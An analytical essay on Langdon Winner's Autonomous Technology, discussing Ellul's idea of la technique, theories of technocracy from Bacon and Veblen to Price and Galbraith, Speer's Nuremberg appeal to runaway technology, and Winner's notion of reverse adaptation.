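# Langdon Winner on Jacques Ellul, Technocracy and Frankenstein in Autonomous Technology

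## The book and the question it asks

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is a work of political theory about the fear that technology has slipped out of human control and follows its own course. Winner, an American political scientist, found this fear among physicists, economists, novelists and philosophers from the early nineteenth century onward. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought that the spread of technical civilization had gone far beyond any human control. The biologist René Dubos thought that technology could not escape control in theory but was doing so in practice. Winner admits that the idea is, on the surface, "patently bizarre" (p. 13). He wanted to know why so many level-headed people had come to hold it, and what truth, if any, it contained.

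Winner came to the subject as a student of political theory at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1960s. His teacher Sheldon Wolin read the manuscript in its earliest stages, and another teacher, Hanna Pitkin, commented on it line by line. The university's leaders had defined it as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service. Winner writes in the preface that the university came to exemplify what he calls technological politics, his theory that technical systems set the conditions under which people live and governments act. He had also spent a summer as an intern systems analyst at the Pentagon, according to TextbookRush's listing for his later book *The Whale and the Reactor*.

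Winner traces the book to a speech that Mario Savio, a leader of the student protest known as the Free Speech Movement, gave on the steps of Berkeley's Sproul Hall on 2 December 1964. Savio said that there comes a time when the operation of the machine is so odious that "you've got to put your bodies upon the gears and upon the wheels" and make it stop. Winner says the speech gave him the first glimmerings of his subject. He also heard in it the contradiction, made clear to him by later events, of having to fight institutions one is fond of. Some people ran Savio's machine and others owned it, and he had a message for them. Winner's question arises when one can no longer be sure that such people are in charge. He was teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by 1977, when the MIT Press published the book.

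### What "autonomous" claims

Winner had trouble with the word "technology" from the start. Webster's dictionary of 1909 defined it as the science of the industrial arts, and the 1961 edition widened it to every means by which a people supplies itself with material goods. Winner thinks ordinary speech has since stretched the word so far that it risks meaning nothing (pp. 8–10). He proposes four narrower terms (pp. 11–12). "Apparatus" covers physical devices such as tools, machines and weapons. "Technique" covers the skills, methods, procedures and routines that people follow. "Organization" covers social arrangements with a technical or productive purpose, such as factories, armies and research teams. "Network" covers large systems that join people and apparatus over great distances. In an electricity supply, the turbine is apparatus, the operator's start-up routine is technique, the utility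 company is an organization, and the grid together with the people who work it is a network. The distinctions matter because hardly anyone believes that a turbine is out of its operators' control, but the claim that nobody controls the grid any longer is at least worth investigating.

"Autonomous technology" is Winner's general label for every claim that "technology is somehow out of control by human agency" (p. 15). He took the adjective from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who wrote that *la technique*, the totality of rational and efficient methods in every field of human activity, had become autonomous. The adjective is an odd one for technology because autonomy means self-government, and in Immanuel Kant's philosophy it belongs to the will, which is free when it follows moral laws that it gives to itself. Kant's opposite term is heteronomy, the rule of the will by outside laws,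 above all the causal laws of nature. Winner applies both terms to machines (p. 16). To call technology autonomous is to deny that it is governed by an outside law, which presumably ought to be human will. The phrase therefore reverses the roles of master and tool, and raises the question of whether people are still autonomous themselves. Ellul wrote, "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy," which Winner describes as a one-for-one exchange.

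The argument here runs together claims of different strength. A thing can escape human will without governing itself, as the weather does. Nor does governing itself require it to govern anyone else. Kant's persons are all autonomous, and none of them loses autonomy because a neighbour has it. Ellul's exchange therefore needs a further premise about how technology constrains people, which doesn't follow from the word "autonomy" alone. Within a page, Winner describes the theories as holding that technology "governs its own course, speed, and destination" (p. 16), but his label also covers the weak claim, so readers have to ask how much each theory asserts.

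The phrase is dramatic partly because it overturns a picture of people as masters of their tools and of nature. Aristotle counted slaves as living instruments, and thought masters could do without them only if shuttles wove and harps played by themselves. Francis Bacon, planning a new science in the seventeenth century, ranked the ambition to rule nature above the ambition to rule other people. Winner complains that this tradition took only one idea of power from politics, the despotic rule of master over slave, and left out membership, participation and consent (p. 20). To someone who can imagine no control except complete command, any shortfall will look like a slave revolt, which may explain some of the language about runaway machines.

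### Three beliefs in doubt

Winner finds three ordinary beliefs underneath the picture of mastery, and he thinks that modern experience has made all of them doubtful (pp. 25–30).

People are supposed to know best what they themselves have made. Winner grants that this idea is ambiguous, but argues that any one person understands very little of all the technologies that affect his or her life. He uses the social critic Paul Goodman's example that most people are helpless when a complicated device breaks down and have to call someone in. This is true, but the person who repairs the device does understand it, so the example shows that knowledge is scattered rather than lost. Winner's case is stronger when he turns to the overview. If mastery means seeing a thing whole, then people who work inside large technical organizations rarely have it, and the professions have come to treat not looking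 beyond one's own segment as a virtue.

Winner also questions the assumption that people control what they make. He points out that the builders of big systems needed another layer of sophisticated technology, the science of cybernetics and an apparatus of "command and control", just to coordinate the networks they already had (pp. 28–29). This evidence is good in one respect, since it comes from the engineers rather than their critics. But adding controls can also be a sign that people are controlling a technology successfully, as when they fit a governor to an engine. Winner says only that the success of these measures was still in doubt.

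Winner is sharpest on the belief that tools are neutral, so that good and harm depend entirely on the user. He asks who would maintain that the technologies of the industrial age were neutral toward the highest ideals of medieval society (p. 29). The factory system favoured some ways of living and ruined others without anyone having to misuse a factory. Winner also mentions Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during much of the Vietnam War, whose mammoth technical systems could not win the war they were designed to win. That example is weaker, because a tool that fails its user may still be neutral.

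Winner concedes that not everyone feels this loss of mastery, and that people whom technical systems serve well will find such observations of little help. But he adds that he had never met a bureaucrat or expert who did not complain of having no real power (p. 30).

### Starting from the symptom

According to Winner, most writers on politics and technology begin with sober, concrete signs and work gradually toward the "incredible specter" of technology out of control. He chose to work backward (p. 18), starting with the extreme claim in its most vivid form, treating it as a symptom, and trying to reach a diagnosis. He can take Heisenberg's or Ellul's alarm seriously without agreeing that machines have a will, just as a doctor can take a pain seriously without accepting the patient's explanation of it. But a symptom can have several causes. We would also expect a widespread feeling of powerlessness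 if a small number of people held the power and kept out of sight.

Two critics had already said something similar, and Winner cites them at the outset (pp. 17–18). The political theorist George Kateb, in his 1963 book *Utopia and Its Enemies*, scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own and make servants of their makers. He attributed it to a dread and dislike of machinery, which he ranked "amongst the stalest and most pervasive emotions of modern life". His criticism applies to the literal version of the idea, which Winner does not hold either. Winner reads the strange life of the machines in such stories as human life, since people have transferred their powers of moving, working and thinking into devices and then meet those powers again as something alien (p. 34). He leaves machines that come alive by themselves to vulgar science fiction films.

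Seymour Melman's objection is harder to deal with. Melman, the author of *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), was answering the physicist Ralph Lapp, who had doubted whether the United States could still control its own arms-making apparatus. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," Melman replied. He thought that talk of people in the grip of a "Frankenstein weapons system" was self-defeating because it drew attention away from the top decision-makers, who could be identified and opposed. His candidates were in the centralized management he found at the center of the Pentagon system, a finding stressed by a reviewer in The New York Review of Books. He put its size at about 15,000 people who negotiated contracts and 40,000 who checked that contractors kept to the rules.

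Winner mostly concedes to both men. He says that their criticisms make a great deal of sense, that his approach is one-sided, and that ideas like these have sometimes been associated with antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He goes ahead because the more obvious ways of talking about politics and technology have overlooked significant questions. That is a fair reason for writing the book, but it doesn't answer Melman. To do that, Winner would have to show that the people at the top, once identified, have few real choices left, and that the technical system took those choices away.

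### Speer's plea

Winner's book includes a test case for the danger that Melman saw. The defendants at Nuremberg made their final statements on 31 August 1946, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *closing statement of the defense*, and Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, used his to warn about technology. He said that the danger grew as the world became more technological, and that nothing stood in the way of "unleashed technology and science" completing the destruction of man. Winner, who quotes this from Speer's memoirs, sums up the plea in his own words as "I am a humble victim of autonomous technology". He attributes this excuse to both Speer and Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and calls it intelligible but unjustifiable (p. 15).

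Speer's actual words are more evasive than the paraphrase. In the same passage he says that the crimes grew so large partly because Hitler was the first who could use the implements of technology to multiply crime. This fits the doctrine of neutral tools, since technology is something that a criminal used, but a few lines later Speer describes it as a force that nothing can stop. The combination is convenient because it assigns the guilt to Hitler, who used the tools, and presents everyone under him as helpless.

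Winner replies briefly that Speer's apology fails "given the historical context in which it stands". In a note he cites the historian Geoffrey Barraclough, who thought the Nazis were distinguished by their primitivism, not their modernity. If Barraclough is right, Speer's premise is false. But this rebuttal would not answer a minister of a thoroughly modern tyranny who made the same plea.

Later work on the trial gives a better reason. Schröder (2016), in *Die (Nicht-)Verantwortung des Technikers* ("The Technician's (Non-)Responsibility"), studied the trial record and the press coverage and concluded that Speer's remarks about technology were always tactical. As a member of the government, Speer accepted a vague "overall responsibility", which no court could punish, but he denied legal guilt on the grounds that his own task was purely technical. He said that nine separate authorities were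 each answerable for some part of the living and working conditions of the forced labourers in his factories. Schröder argues that a man who could describe the whole administration and say who was responsible for what had hardly lost his way in it, so the plea was a rationalization after the event.

In *Hitler and the romantic illusion*, Speer (1979) later admitted that at Nuremberg he seemed to have avoided saying frankly that he had been "the master of technology". He also called Hitler decidedly anti-modern, a man who resisted the machine gun and the jet fighter, which fits Barraclough's view. Speer's testimony calls for caution, particularly where it makes him sound important, but his admission about his own role weakens his defence. In a 1977 affidavit, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials*, he named hatred of the Jews, not machinery, as Hitler's driving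 force.

Winner also remarks that Speer's European and American audience accepted the defence willingly, and most of it did. Schröder found that German newspapers in 1946 treated Speer as a star witness against Hitler, while the *Washington Post* turned his warning into an argument for the Cold War. Dissent's *Nazi With A Human Face?* reported enthusiastic reviews of the memoirs in the English and American press. According to The New York Review of Books, the pose of the simple technician probably helped to save him from a heavier sentence than his twenty years. The Soviet prosecutors, however, were never taken in, and in 1971 a correspondent of The New York Review of Books thanked Barraclough for discrediting the memoirs for good.

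A system can be hard for anyone to steer and still contain people, such as Speer, who knew what was going on and had the power to refuse. A theory of autonomous technology has to allow for such people, or it will end up excusing them.

### Who governs, what governs, and what makers owe

Winner approaches the problem through other people's books, and he asks different questions of different books. He asks who governs when he discusses theories of technocracy (rule by scientific and technical experts). The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued after the First World War that engineers rather than businessmen should run industry. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in the 1960s that power in the large corporation had already passed to the "technostructure", his name for everyone who brings specialized knowledge to group decisions.

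Winner turns to Ellul with the question of what governs. Ellul, whose *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954 and in English ten years later, believed that *la technique* follows its own laws whoever is nominally in command. Winner uses Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a novel about a young man who makes a living being and then abandons it, to ask what makers owe to the things they make.

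## Winner on rule by experts, from Veblen to Galbraith

Technocracy is the most familiar way of connecting technology with political power, and Winner examines it (pp. 135–172) before turning to less familiar ones. On this view, technology that seems out of control may be controlled by the people who understand it, who have shut everyone else out. Some writers have proposed rule by experts and others have dreaded it, but Winner thinks the reasoning has hardly changed since the seventeenth century.

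Technocratic writers reason that because science discovers how nature works and technology puts the discoveries to use, the greatest power in any society is the power of nature. Wealth, popularity and social rank are weak by comparison. Authority, the right to be obeyed, then follows from performance, because people respect those who do extraordinary things, and a society that can't run without its engineers will come to see them as its rightful rulers (p. 139). On this view, ordinary citizens can't follow the decisions that matter, so consulting them would only cause confusion. Winner finds that technocratic writers reject even letting citizens vote on goals while experts choose the means, since they think the benefits of technology are so obvious that everyone will welcome them. They consider elected representatives equally irrelevant because representatives know no more than the people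 who elected them (pp. 146–147).

The weak step in the argument is inferring that experts are entitled to rule because they are needed. Coal miners were indispensable to Victorian Britain but did not govern it. Expertise also settles less than the argument requires, since an engineer can calculate how high a dam must be without knowing whether the valley should be flooded. Winner calls these ideas "basically unpolitical", but he spends more time on whether they describe what is happening than on whether they justify anyone's rule.

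Winner's first example is Francis Bacon's unfinished story *New Atlantis*. Sailors reach the island of Bensalem, where a scientific academy called Salomon's House investigates everything in nature. One of its Fathers rides through the city like an emperor, blessing the people in silence, and tells the visitors that the scientists keep some of their discoveries from the state. Winner concludes that the scientists really govern and that politics has dwindled to administration and ritual (p. 138). But Bacon also mentions a king and city governors and never explains what they do, so Winner's conclusion rests partly on what the unfinished story leaves out.

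Henri de Saint-Simon, who wrote in France after the Revolution, was more definite. He complained that the revolutionaries had tried to improve the machinery of government when they should have put administration first. As Winner describes the plan (p. 141), two hundred engineers and a few artists would sit in a Chamber of Inventions to draw up projects for all of France. Mathematicians and pure scientists would judge the projects in a Chamber of Review, and a Chamber of Deputies of industrialists would carry them out. Members would qualify by professional competence rather than by election.

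### Veblen's engineers

Veblen (1921), in *The Engineers and the Price System*, removed the industrialists from the ruling group. His opening chapter, *On the Nature and Uses of Sabotage*, restores the older sense of "sabotage", going slow, at a time when most Americans associated the word with explosives. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, had defined it as the "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency". Veblen thought this described what businessmen did every day. They judged everything by price and profit, so they held production below what the machines could deliver and left equipment and workers idle whenever full output would not pay.

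Veblen had another reason for preferring engineers. Industry had once depended on separate craftsmen with their own tools, but it had become a single system of interlocking mechanical processes, in which interference at one point disturbs the rest. Only people who understood the processes could run it well, and Veblen thought that engineers were in practice already running it. They could take over through a general strike. He did not expect them to do so soon, because they had no sense of themselves as a class, and he wrote that there need be "no fear, and no hope" of a revolution in America under existing circumstances. He still ended the book with a memorandum on a "practicable soviet of technicians". He believed that as the system grew more tightly connected, continued sabotage would eventually make it collapse.

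Veblen makes a good case that profit and full production can conflict, but it is less clear that engineers would know what to produce. Prices at least reflect what some people are willing to pay for, and a council of technicians would need another way to choose between tractors and pianos. Veblen also said little about the political standing of people who were not engineers. Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, said more bluntly that some men are born to command and others to obey. Winner thinks that Albert Speer was responding to Spengler's call to the heroic engineer (p. 146), which fits awkwardly with Speer's later pose as a mere technician.

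### Looking for the elite

Political scientists had a standard method for checking whether a group like this existed (pp. 147–150). They looked for people who had similar social backgrounds, shared an ideology, wanted power in general, could communicate and act as a group, and had direct access to positions of command. Winner gives no source for this list. He reports that scientists, engineers and managers have some access to power, in varying degrees, but show none of the other traits. They organize to protect their professions, and otherwise they "provide services, command a price, and leave the rest alone." Jean Meynaud, who studied the technocrats of France, concluded that they had not achieved complete predominance over any contemporary government. But a group could decide a great deal without complete predominance.

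The history of Technocracy Inc. is more damaging to Veblen. Howard Scott based the movement largely on Veblen's ideas and promised abundance for everyone if the best technicians ran the American economy according to a master plan. Hundreds of men in grey suits drove across the country in identical grey cars to spread the message. Winner says the public ignored the movement in the 1930s and 1940s and, much worse, so did the technicians. He calls the organization a collection of crackpots at best and "an inept swindle" at worst.

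Winner doesn't think this settles the problem. People had been looking for a united group that visibly rises to the top of society. He says this picture "held us captive" (p. 150), a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Experts who share no ambition and never meet can still leave citizens with nothing to decide if each controls a matter that outsiders can't understand. The test does refute Veblen's forecast of a class that would seize power, but it wasn't designed to measure how much influence voters have.

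### Price's balance of knowledge

Don K. Price, an American political scientist, had dropped the idea of a single elite in *The Scientific Estate* (1965), which Winner considered the best book on science and politics. Price held that government money for research had blurred the line between public and private business, and that policy now came out of dealings among four groups, which he called estates after the orders of medieval society. In his account, scientists seek truth, professionals such as engineers and doctors apply knowledge within a limited field, administrators combine many kinds of expertise to run an organization, and politicians answer to the voters.

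Price placed the estates along a spectrum from truth to power. The closer an estate is to truth, the more freedom it should have to govern itself, while estates nearer to power should be less free to organize as closed bodies and must submit more to the electorate. A physicist's work can therefore be judged by other physicists, but a senator has to face an election. Price believed that American practice already followed this principle. The estates needed and restrained one another, which gave the country a new set of checks and balances that was not in the Constitution.

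Winner objects that politicians bring no comparable knowledge to this balance (pp. 157–159). The objection works against Price, who had said that the new checks depended on "no legal provisions" and rested on respect for scientific truth and professional expertise. On those terms the estate with the least expertise will have the weakest check, and Price himself described politicians and citizens as badly out of their depth. The objection would not work against someone who relied on Congress's legal power to refuse money, because a check of that kind doesn't require equal knowledge, just as a patient can dismiss a surgeon without being able to operate.

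Winner also complains that Price accepts the alliance of government and large corporations as a fact of modern life and only then asks how to keep power in balance. In military and aerospace work, all four estates could cooperate in wasting public money, and their dependence on one another is no check when they all gain from the waste. H. L. Nieburg, a critic Winner cites, described contracts that repaid a company's costs and added a fee, so that overspending could increase the company's reward.

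### Galbraith's technostructure

John Kenneth Galbraith was more worried than Price about where this was leading. In *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith (1967) began with what he called the imperatives of technology. To apply specialized knowledge to a job as large as making a car, a firm has to break the job into small parts. This lengthens the time from start to finish, ties up more capital, commits money and equipment to one particular task, and requires specialists and an organization to coordinate them. Henry Ford's company began production in 1903 with $28,000 in cash from its shareholders and about 125 workers, and the machine shop that made its engines could have switched to steam power within hours. The Ford Mustang of 1964 took three and a half years to prepare. Tooling alone cost $50 million, and most of that work would have been useless for a different car.

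A company that has committed itself so far ahead can't wait to see what the market will do. It has to plan, which for Galbraith means controlling its supplies, its prices and, as far as possible, its customers. Planning requires still more specialists, and no single person can judge everything they know. Decisions therefore pass to groups, and a superior who overrules a group is usually replacing tested information with a guess. Galbraith had seen this when he ran American price controls during the Second World War. By the time a decision reached his office, lawyers, economists and accountants had worked on it, and he found himself almost helpless to change it.

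In Galbraith's account, the members of the technostructure want autonomy because outside interference spoils their work, not necessarily because they crave power. A steady profit gives them that autonomy, since a firm that pays its usual dividend and invests out of its own earnings does not depend on the goodwill of shareholders or banks. Once profit is steady, they prefer growth to the largest possible profit, because growth brings them promotions and more interesting work. As evidence that this arrangement was secure, Galbraith pointed out how rarely America's hundred biggest industrial companies made a loss. In all but two years from 1954 to 1976, fewer than five of them did.

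The same need for control leads to what Galbraith called the revised sequence, in which the firm decides what it will make and then persuades people to want it. In the textbook sequence, consumers decide what they want and firms respond. In Winner's version, consumer preference, political decision and social goals are all "dragged in train" (p. 166). Galbraith is more careful, saying that the two sequences exist side by side, like a reversible chemical reaction, and that consumers can still refuse. Winner's stronger wording suits his own idea of reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the technical means they have.

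*Government and the Corporations*, a review in The New Republic, found little in Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* that was new to specialists except the labels. Winner had the same complaint about the whole literature, in which he thought writers kept rediscovering Veblen. Galbraith did add a rescuer, the "scientific and educational estate." In his 1966 BBC lectures, also titled *The New Industrial State*, he said that this group must become aware of its power and of its obligation to use it. University intellectuals would speak for beauty, the environment and the other things that the industrial system neglected, and the state would act on what they said.

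Winner thinks Galbraith had already ruled this out (pp. 167–169). Galbraith says that the unions have made their peace with the corporation, consumers respond to its advertising, and politicians want the same growth it wants. The universities train its staff, and even his own field, economics, had by his account adapted to the industrial system's goals. He exempted the classics, the humanities and some of the social sciences, and Winner responds, "Oh, bright hope in yonder classics department!" Galbraith later lost some of his confidence. In his introduction to the 1985 edition, he wrote that the Reagan administration had turned the educational and scientific estate into an opposition force, and that "There is more power in being in power."

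The charge is sound against Galbraith's choice of rescuer, but it proves less about reform in general. In his first edition, Galbraith used public spending on supersonic air travel as an example of something above social criticism. Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and he had to withdraw the example. He also observed that regulation of drug and cigarette advertising, once fiercely resisted in the name of free choice, had become widely accepted. Opposition to the technostructure had evidently arisen, so Galbraith had overstated its control, and Winner was wrong to treat his account as a reliable guide to what reformers could do.

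### Whether the owners had left

Winner also questioned Galbraith's portrayal of shareholders as scattered and content. He wondered whether the technostructure might really be working within tacit limits set by a financial and business elite, but he left the question open (pp. 169–170).

The question mattered to the left. Skidelsky (1996), in *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?*, recalls that Galbraith's earlier theory, in which big unions and big buyers held corporations in check, had influenced British Labour Party thinkers because it seemed to remove the case for wholesale nationalization. The socialist writer Miliband saw *The New Industrial State* as another version of the familiar claim that capitalism had changed so much that nobody needed to abolish it, which would be false if owners still ruled behind the scenes.

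Galbraith had real evidence that owners were weak. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. wanted to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, who had been involved in a corrupt oil deal. Rockefeller had 14.9 per cent of the voting stock behind him, a public scandal in his favour and a great deal of money to spend, and he still did not win by a wide margin. But Galbraith also explained when owners would regain power. A firm that loses money has to raise capital from outsiders, who can then ask questions and impose terms. He admitted that smaller firms already had to worry about takeovers, but thought the largest were too expensive for anyone to buy.

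That protection failed in the 1980s. In 1988 the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts won RJR Nabisco for about $25 billion, outbidding a group led by the company's chief executive. Large shareholders pressed other managers for higher returns, and boards increasingly paid executives in stock so that they would care about its price. In his 1985 introduction Galbraith conceded that he had not foreseen the takeover movement, but he interpreted it as another way for managers to make their firms grow. That interpretation hardly fits a manager who loses his company to a higher bidder, though it may fit one who buys up other companies.

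Part of the theory survives. In a foreword to the 2007 edition, Galbraith's son James argues that financiers could squeeze or wreck a company but could not really run it, because they did not understand its core technical work. An investor who demands a higher return still depends on engineers to design the product. But the investor can also close the laboratory, which counts against the elder Galbraith's claim that the industrial system needed an autonomous technostructure to function.

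Later events make Winner's doubt look shrewd. Shareholders had kept the legal right to choose directors, which proved powerful once someone organized its use. Owners may still have been as passive in 1967 as Galbraith said and become active only afterwards. The events also count against Galbraith's argument from the imperatives of technology. Industrial technology did not become simpler after 1980, so by his reasoning the technostructure should have grown more independent. James Galbraith attributes the reversal largely to political decisions, above all the Federal Reserve's decision to impose interest rates of 20 per cent in the early 1980s.

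### Technicians after the revolution

In a later chapter, Winner answers the objection a Marxist would make to both American authors, that they overlooked the obvious remedy of taking the machines away from their owners. By that point, in a section called "The Revolution and Its Tools" (pp. 262–278), he has moved from asking who governs to asking what governs. He claims that whoever is in control, whatever their class, will have to take "approximately the same steps" to maintain large technical systems.

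His example is Lenin, who promised in *State and Revolution*, written just before the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, that workers would run the state and the factories themselves. Lenin also agreed with Friedrich Engels that a railway or a ship at sea cannot function without some subordination. He saw no conflict between these views because he thought that engineers would obey the armed workers as they had obeyed the capitalists, and that capitalism had made administration so simple that anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could take a turn at it. In 1918 he called for Russia to study and try out the Taylor system, the American method of timing and standardizing each movement of a worker's job.

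Winner sees two dangers in this plan. The technicians might become a new ruling class, as the older theories of technocracy would predict. He is more concerned that efficient production and workers' control might conflict even if the technicians remained loyal. Lenin expected technology to break down the division between mental and manual work, but Winner replies that advanced systems nearly always need more specialists and more levels of authority. He doubts that any society can have both the output of modern industry and a communal life without hierarchy, and he answers those who hope for both with "a firm 'no'" (p. 275).

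He finds confirmation in the Soviet Union, which he judged a remarkable success in production and military security and a miserable failure at abolishing classes or giving workers control. His praise has aged badly, since the Soviet economy was already slowing when he wrote and the state collapsed in 1991. His judgment about classes and workers' control is sound, but he admits that war, economic crisis and the leaders' personalities also shaped the outcome. He doesn't discuss a further difficulty, which is that Soviet workers never had the control Lenin had promised them. The Bolsheviks put single managers in charge of the factories within a few years of the revolution and suppressed the workers' groups that objected, so we can't learn from the Soviet case whether the machinery would have defeated workers' control.

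## What Winner takes from Ellul and what he rejects

As he moves on from theories of technocracy, Winner turns from the question "Who governs?" to "What governs?" (p. 173), and his comparison of Soviet and capitalist industry depends on this change. Liberal political scientists and Marxists answer the first question differently, but both look for people in positions of power and compare how much control they have. Winner thinks this leaves out the second question, which he finds equally interesting. A new transport minister, for example, inherits roads, fuel supplies, repair crews and millions of people who have arranged their lives around driving. If any competent minister would have to do much the same things, we learn more about transport policy by studying the roads than by studying the minister. Winner draws on several writers here, including Lewis Mumford and Herbert Marcuse, but his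 central idea comes from Ellul.

### La technique

In a note to the reader of *The Technological Society*, quoted in *Coming to Grips with Ellul* (2006), Ellul (1964) defines *la technique* as every method, in any activity, that people have worked out by reason and that has "absolute efficiency" for its stage of development. He says the term does not mean machines, technology or any particular procedure. The book is therefore not mainly about machines, and it has sections on economic planning, propaganda, vocational guidance, sport and medicine. A runner's training schedule is as much a part of *la technique* as a lathe is, because someone has analysed running and worked out the best way to do it.

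Ellul thought that earlier societies had tools and methods but limited their use. The Greeks distrusted technique as immoderate, and medieval Christians asked whether each new method was righteous. In the eighteenth century, several conditions together ended this restraint (pp. 122–123). Europe had a long accumulation of inventions, a growing population, and an economy stable enough to support new methods and flexible enough to absorb them. The guilds, communes and other groups that had held people together were breaking up, and people clearly intended to apply technique everywhere. They adopted each method because it worked for their own purpose, and nobody was responsible for considering the combined effects.

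Winner agrees that Greek and medieval ideals did little to encourage invention, but he doubts that they held it back (pp. 120–121). Plato complained that the leaders of Athens had stuffed the city with harbours, docks and walls, which suggests that philosophers had little influence on them. When inventions were actually suppressed, the motives were more ordinary. In 1578, for example, the council of Nuremberg destroyed a craftsman's lathe because he had arranged to sell it to a goldsmith. Ellul himself says that the Greeks looked down on manual labour because slaves did it, so their restraint may have owed less to wisdom than it seems.

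### Growth without a grower

Ellul considered technique autonomous partly because of what he called self-augmentation, which Winner reconstructs (pp. 60–66). People nearly everywhere want better methods, and they have organized research to look for them. Each new method then supplies material for others, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Since one advance can feed several more, Ellul concluded that technical progress is geometric. He thought a single technique might reach a limit, but he saw no limit for technique as a whole. He also thought the process did not need geniuses, because anyone with up-to-date training could take the next step.

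The best evidence for this is simultaneous invention. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber found that the telegraph, the telephone, photography and the periodic law of the elements each came from two or more people working independently at about the same time. If Alexander Graham Bell had not produced a telephone in 1876, Elisha Gray would have. This is good evidence that inventors are replaceable, but it does not show that a society has to use what they invent. Winner himself mentions Hero of Alexandria, whose steam engine remained a toy and whose cart on wooden rails wheeled gods onto the stage (pp. 73–74). Ellul could reply that Alexandria lacked the modern appetite for new methods. But then that appetite explains much of why inventions get used, and it might change again.

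Winner looks for confirmation in what scientists have said about their own work. Heisenberg recalled the day in 1945 when he and other captured German physicists learned about Hiroshima (pp. 68–70). He argued that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, someone else would have done so within a few years, so Hahn bore no greater responsibility than anyone else who might have made the discovery. Heisenberg was probably right about the discovery, but his conclusion about responsibility doesn't follow. A getaway driver is responsible for his part in a robbery even if the gang could have used another driver. Hahn may have been blameless, but because he wasn't trying to make a weapon.

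Winner also says that nobody at present will consider slowing research, and then reports that molecular biologists had halted part of their work on DNA in 1974 and 1975 (p. 72). They resumed after deciding that existing safeguards were adequate. Winner treats the episode as a sign of how strong the momentum was, but Ellul's theory gives us little reason to expect that the biologists would stop at all.

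### The one best way

Ellul also denied that growth of this kind leaves people free to choose among the methods on offer. In a passage Winner quotes (p. 236), Ellul describes the human being as "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques". Someone who compares two methods and takes the more efficient one has done nothing a machine couldn't do. Ellul called this the search for the "one best means" in every field. This supports his claim that technical autonomy leaves no room for human autonomy, because if every choice is really a calculation, human will adds nothing to it.

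But efficiency depends on what one is trying to achieve. Ellul says in the same passage that people abandon a method that was excellent from one point of view because it is less efficient from another. Somebody has to choose the point of view. One hospital may treat more patients in a day while another has more patients who stay well, and we can't calculate which is better until we decide what we want from a hospital.

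Ellul answers in his last chapter that people have stopped making such decisions. He writes that their means have grown so large that the ends seem to vanish. He points to the scientists at Los Alamos, who lived isolated in the desert and gave up the comfort that technology had once promised. This is a poor example, because those scientists had the unusually definite purpose of building an atomic bomb. Ellul is more convincing on rising living standards and hygiene, which he thought were ceasing to be obvious goals.

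### What Winner accepts

Winner says that his notion of autonomous technology comes most directly from Ellul (p. 15), and he defends Ellul's definition against critics who found it too broad (p. 9). He doubts the phrase "absolute efficiency", but thinks the rest of the definition closely matches what English speakers now mean by "technology". This defence is odd, because Winner also complains that the English word has almost stopped meaning anything. It works if Ellul only wanted to name a subject, but the breadth is a problem if *la technique* is also a cause that explains other things. Winner evidently felt the need for narrower terms, since he went on to define four of his own.

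Winner also defends Ellul against a common misreading (pp. 62–63). Ellul knew that governments decide which research to fund, but his claim was about the whole body of techniques. He was following the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who treated a country's suicide rate as a fact about its society rather than a sum of private decisions. Winner asks whether this method assumes from the start that individuals don't matter, and he doesn't fully resolve the worry. Even if the method is sound, it limits what Ellul can conclude. The growth of technique as a whole could be beyond anyone's control while voters could still stop a particular dam or reactor, and voters usually argue about particular projects like these.

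Winner most values Ellul's account of technical narrowness (pp. 128–130), in which specialists learn to consider only the few factors in a situation that they can work on. Winner finds the same habit in painters who treat a canvas as a problem of colour and form, and in political scientists who keep improving their survey methods and lose interest in political wisdom. Even people who want to save the natural world respond with computer models and plans for global management. This account helps explain how careful, well-trained people can produce a result that none of them intended.

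### Explaining too much

Winner nevertheless calls Ellul the "most notorious of the reductionists" (p. 177). In his view, Ellul stretches *la technique* to cover everything from skyscrapers to roller skating, and then treats any apparent counterexample as part of it. For example, planning and public opinion might seem able to restrain technique, but Ellul presents them as its products.

In the last chapter of *The Technological Society*, Ellul begins by saying that it is "vanity to pretend" that the technical world can be checked or guided. When engineers propose new devices to help people master the old ones, he replies that these are simply more techniques. When humanists propose to subordinate technique to human purposes, he calls this a pious hope with no chance of influencing anything. He thus counts any effective remedy as technique and dismisses the rest as ineffective, so under his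 categories no event could show that people had regained control.

Winner overstates his criticism when he calls Ellul's arguments "totally nonfalsifiable", since he has already shown that Ellul got several facts wrong, including how discoveries come about. Claims about the Greeks or the growth of invention can be shown to be false. The criticism does apply to Ellul's central thesis, which doesn't depend on whether those claims are true.

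He also objects that Ellul and similar writers claim more certainty than the subject allows (pp. 130–134). Police methods and propaganda helped twentieth-century dictatorships, but Winner thinks it is an overstatement to explain totalitarianism wholly or substantially by an obsession with technique. He is right, because democracies had radio and police files too, so Ellul needs something besides technique to explain why they used them differently.

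Other readers had similar reservations. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, recalls that when a 1962 conference considered Ellul's ideas, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of what Ellul said but thought he made technology into a Frankenstein's monster. The philosopher Pitt (1987), in *The autonomy of technology*, rejected more of Ellul's view, arguing that talk of autonomy commits people to a fundamentally wrong approach to technology. Winner's position falls between Ong's and Pitt's. He keeps the word "autonomous" to name a puzzle and tries to find a more modest claim behind it.

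### Reverse adaptation

Winner's own theory, technological politics, describes "a tendency increasingly characteristic of the modern age" (p. 175), not the full range of relationships in any existing society. Love and friendship, for example, have not yet adapted to technical routine. The theory includes reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to match the available means (p. 229). They come to want what their existing tools can deliver, rather than finding tools for what they already want.

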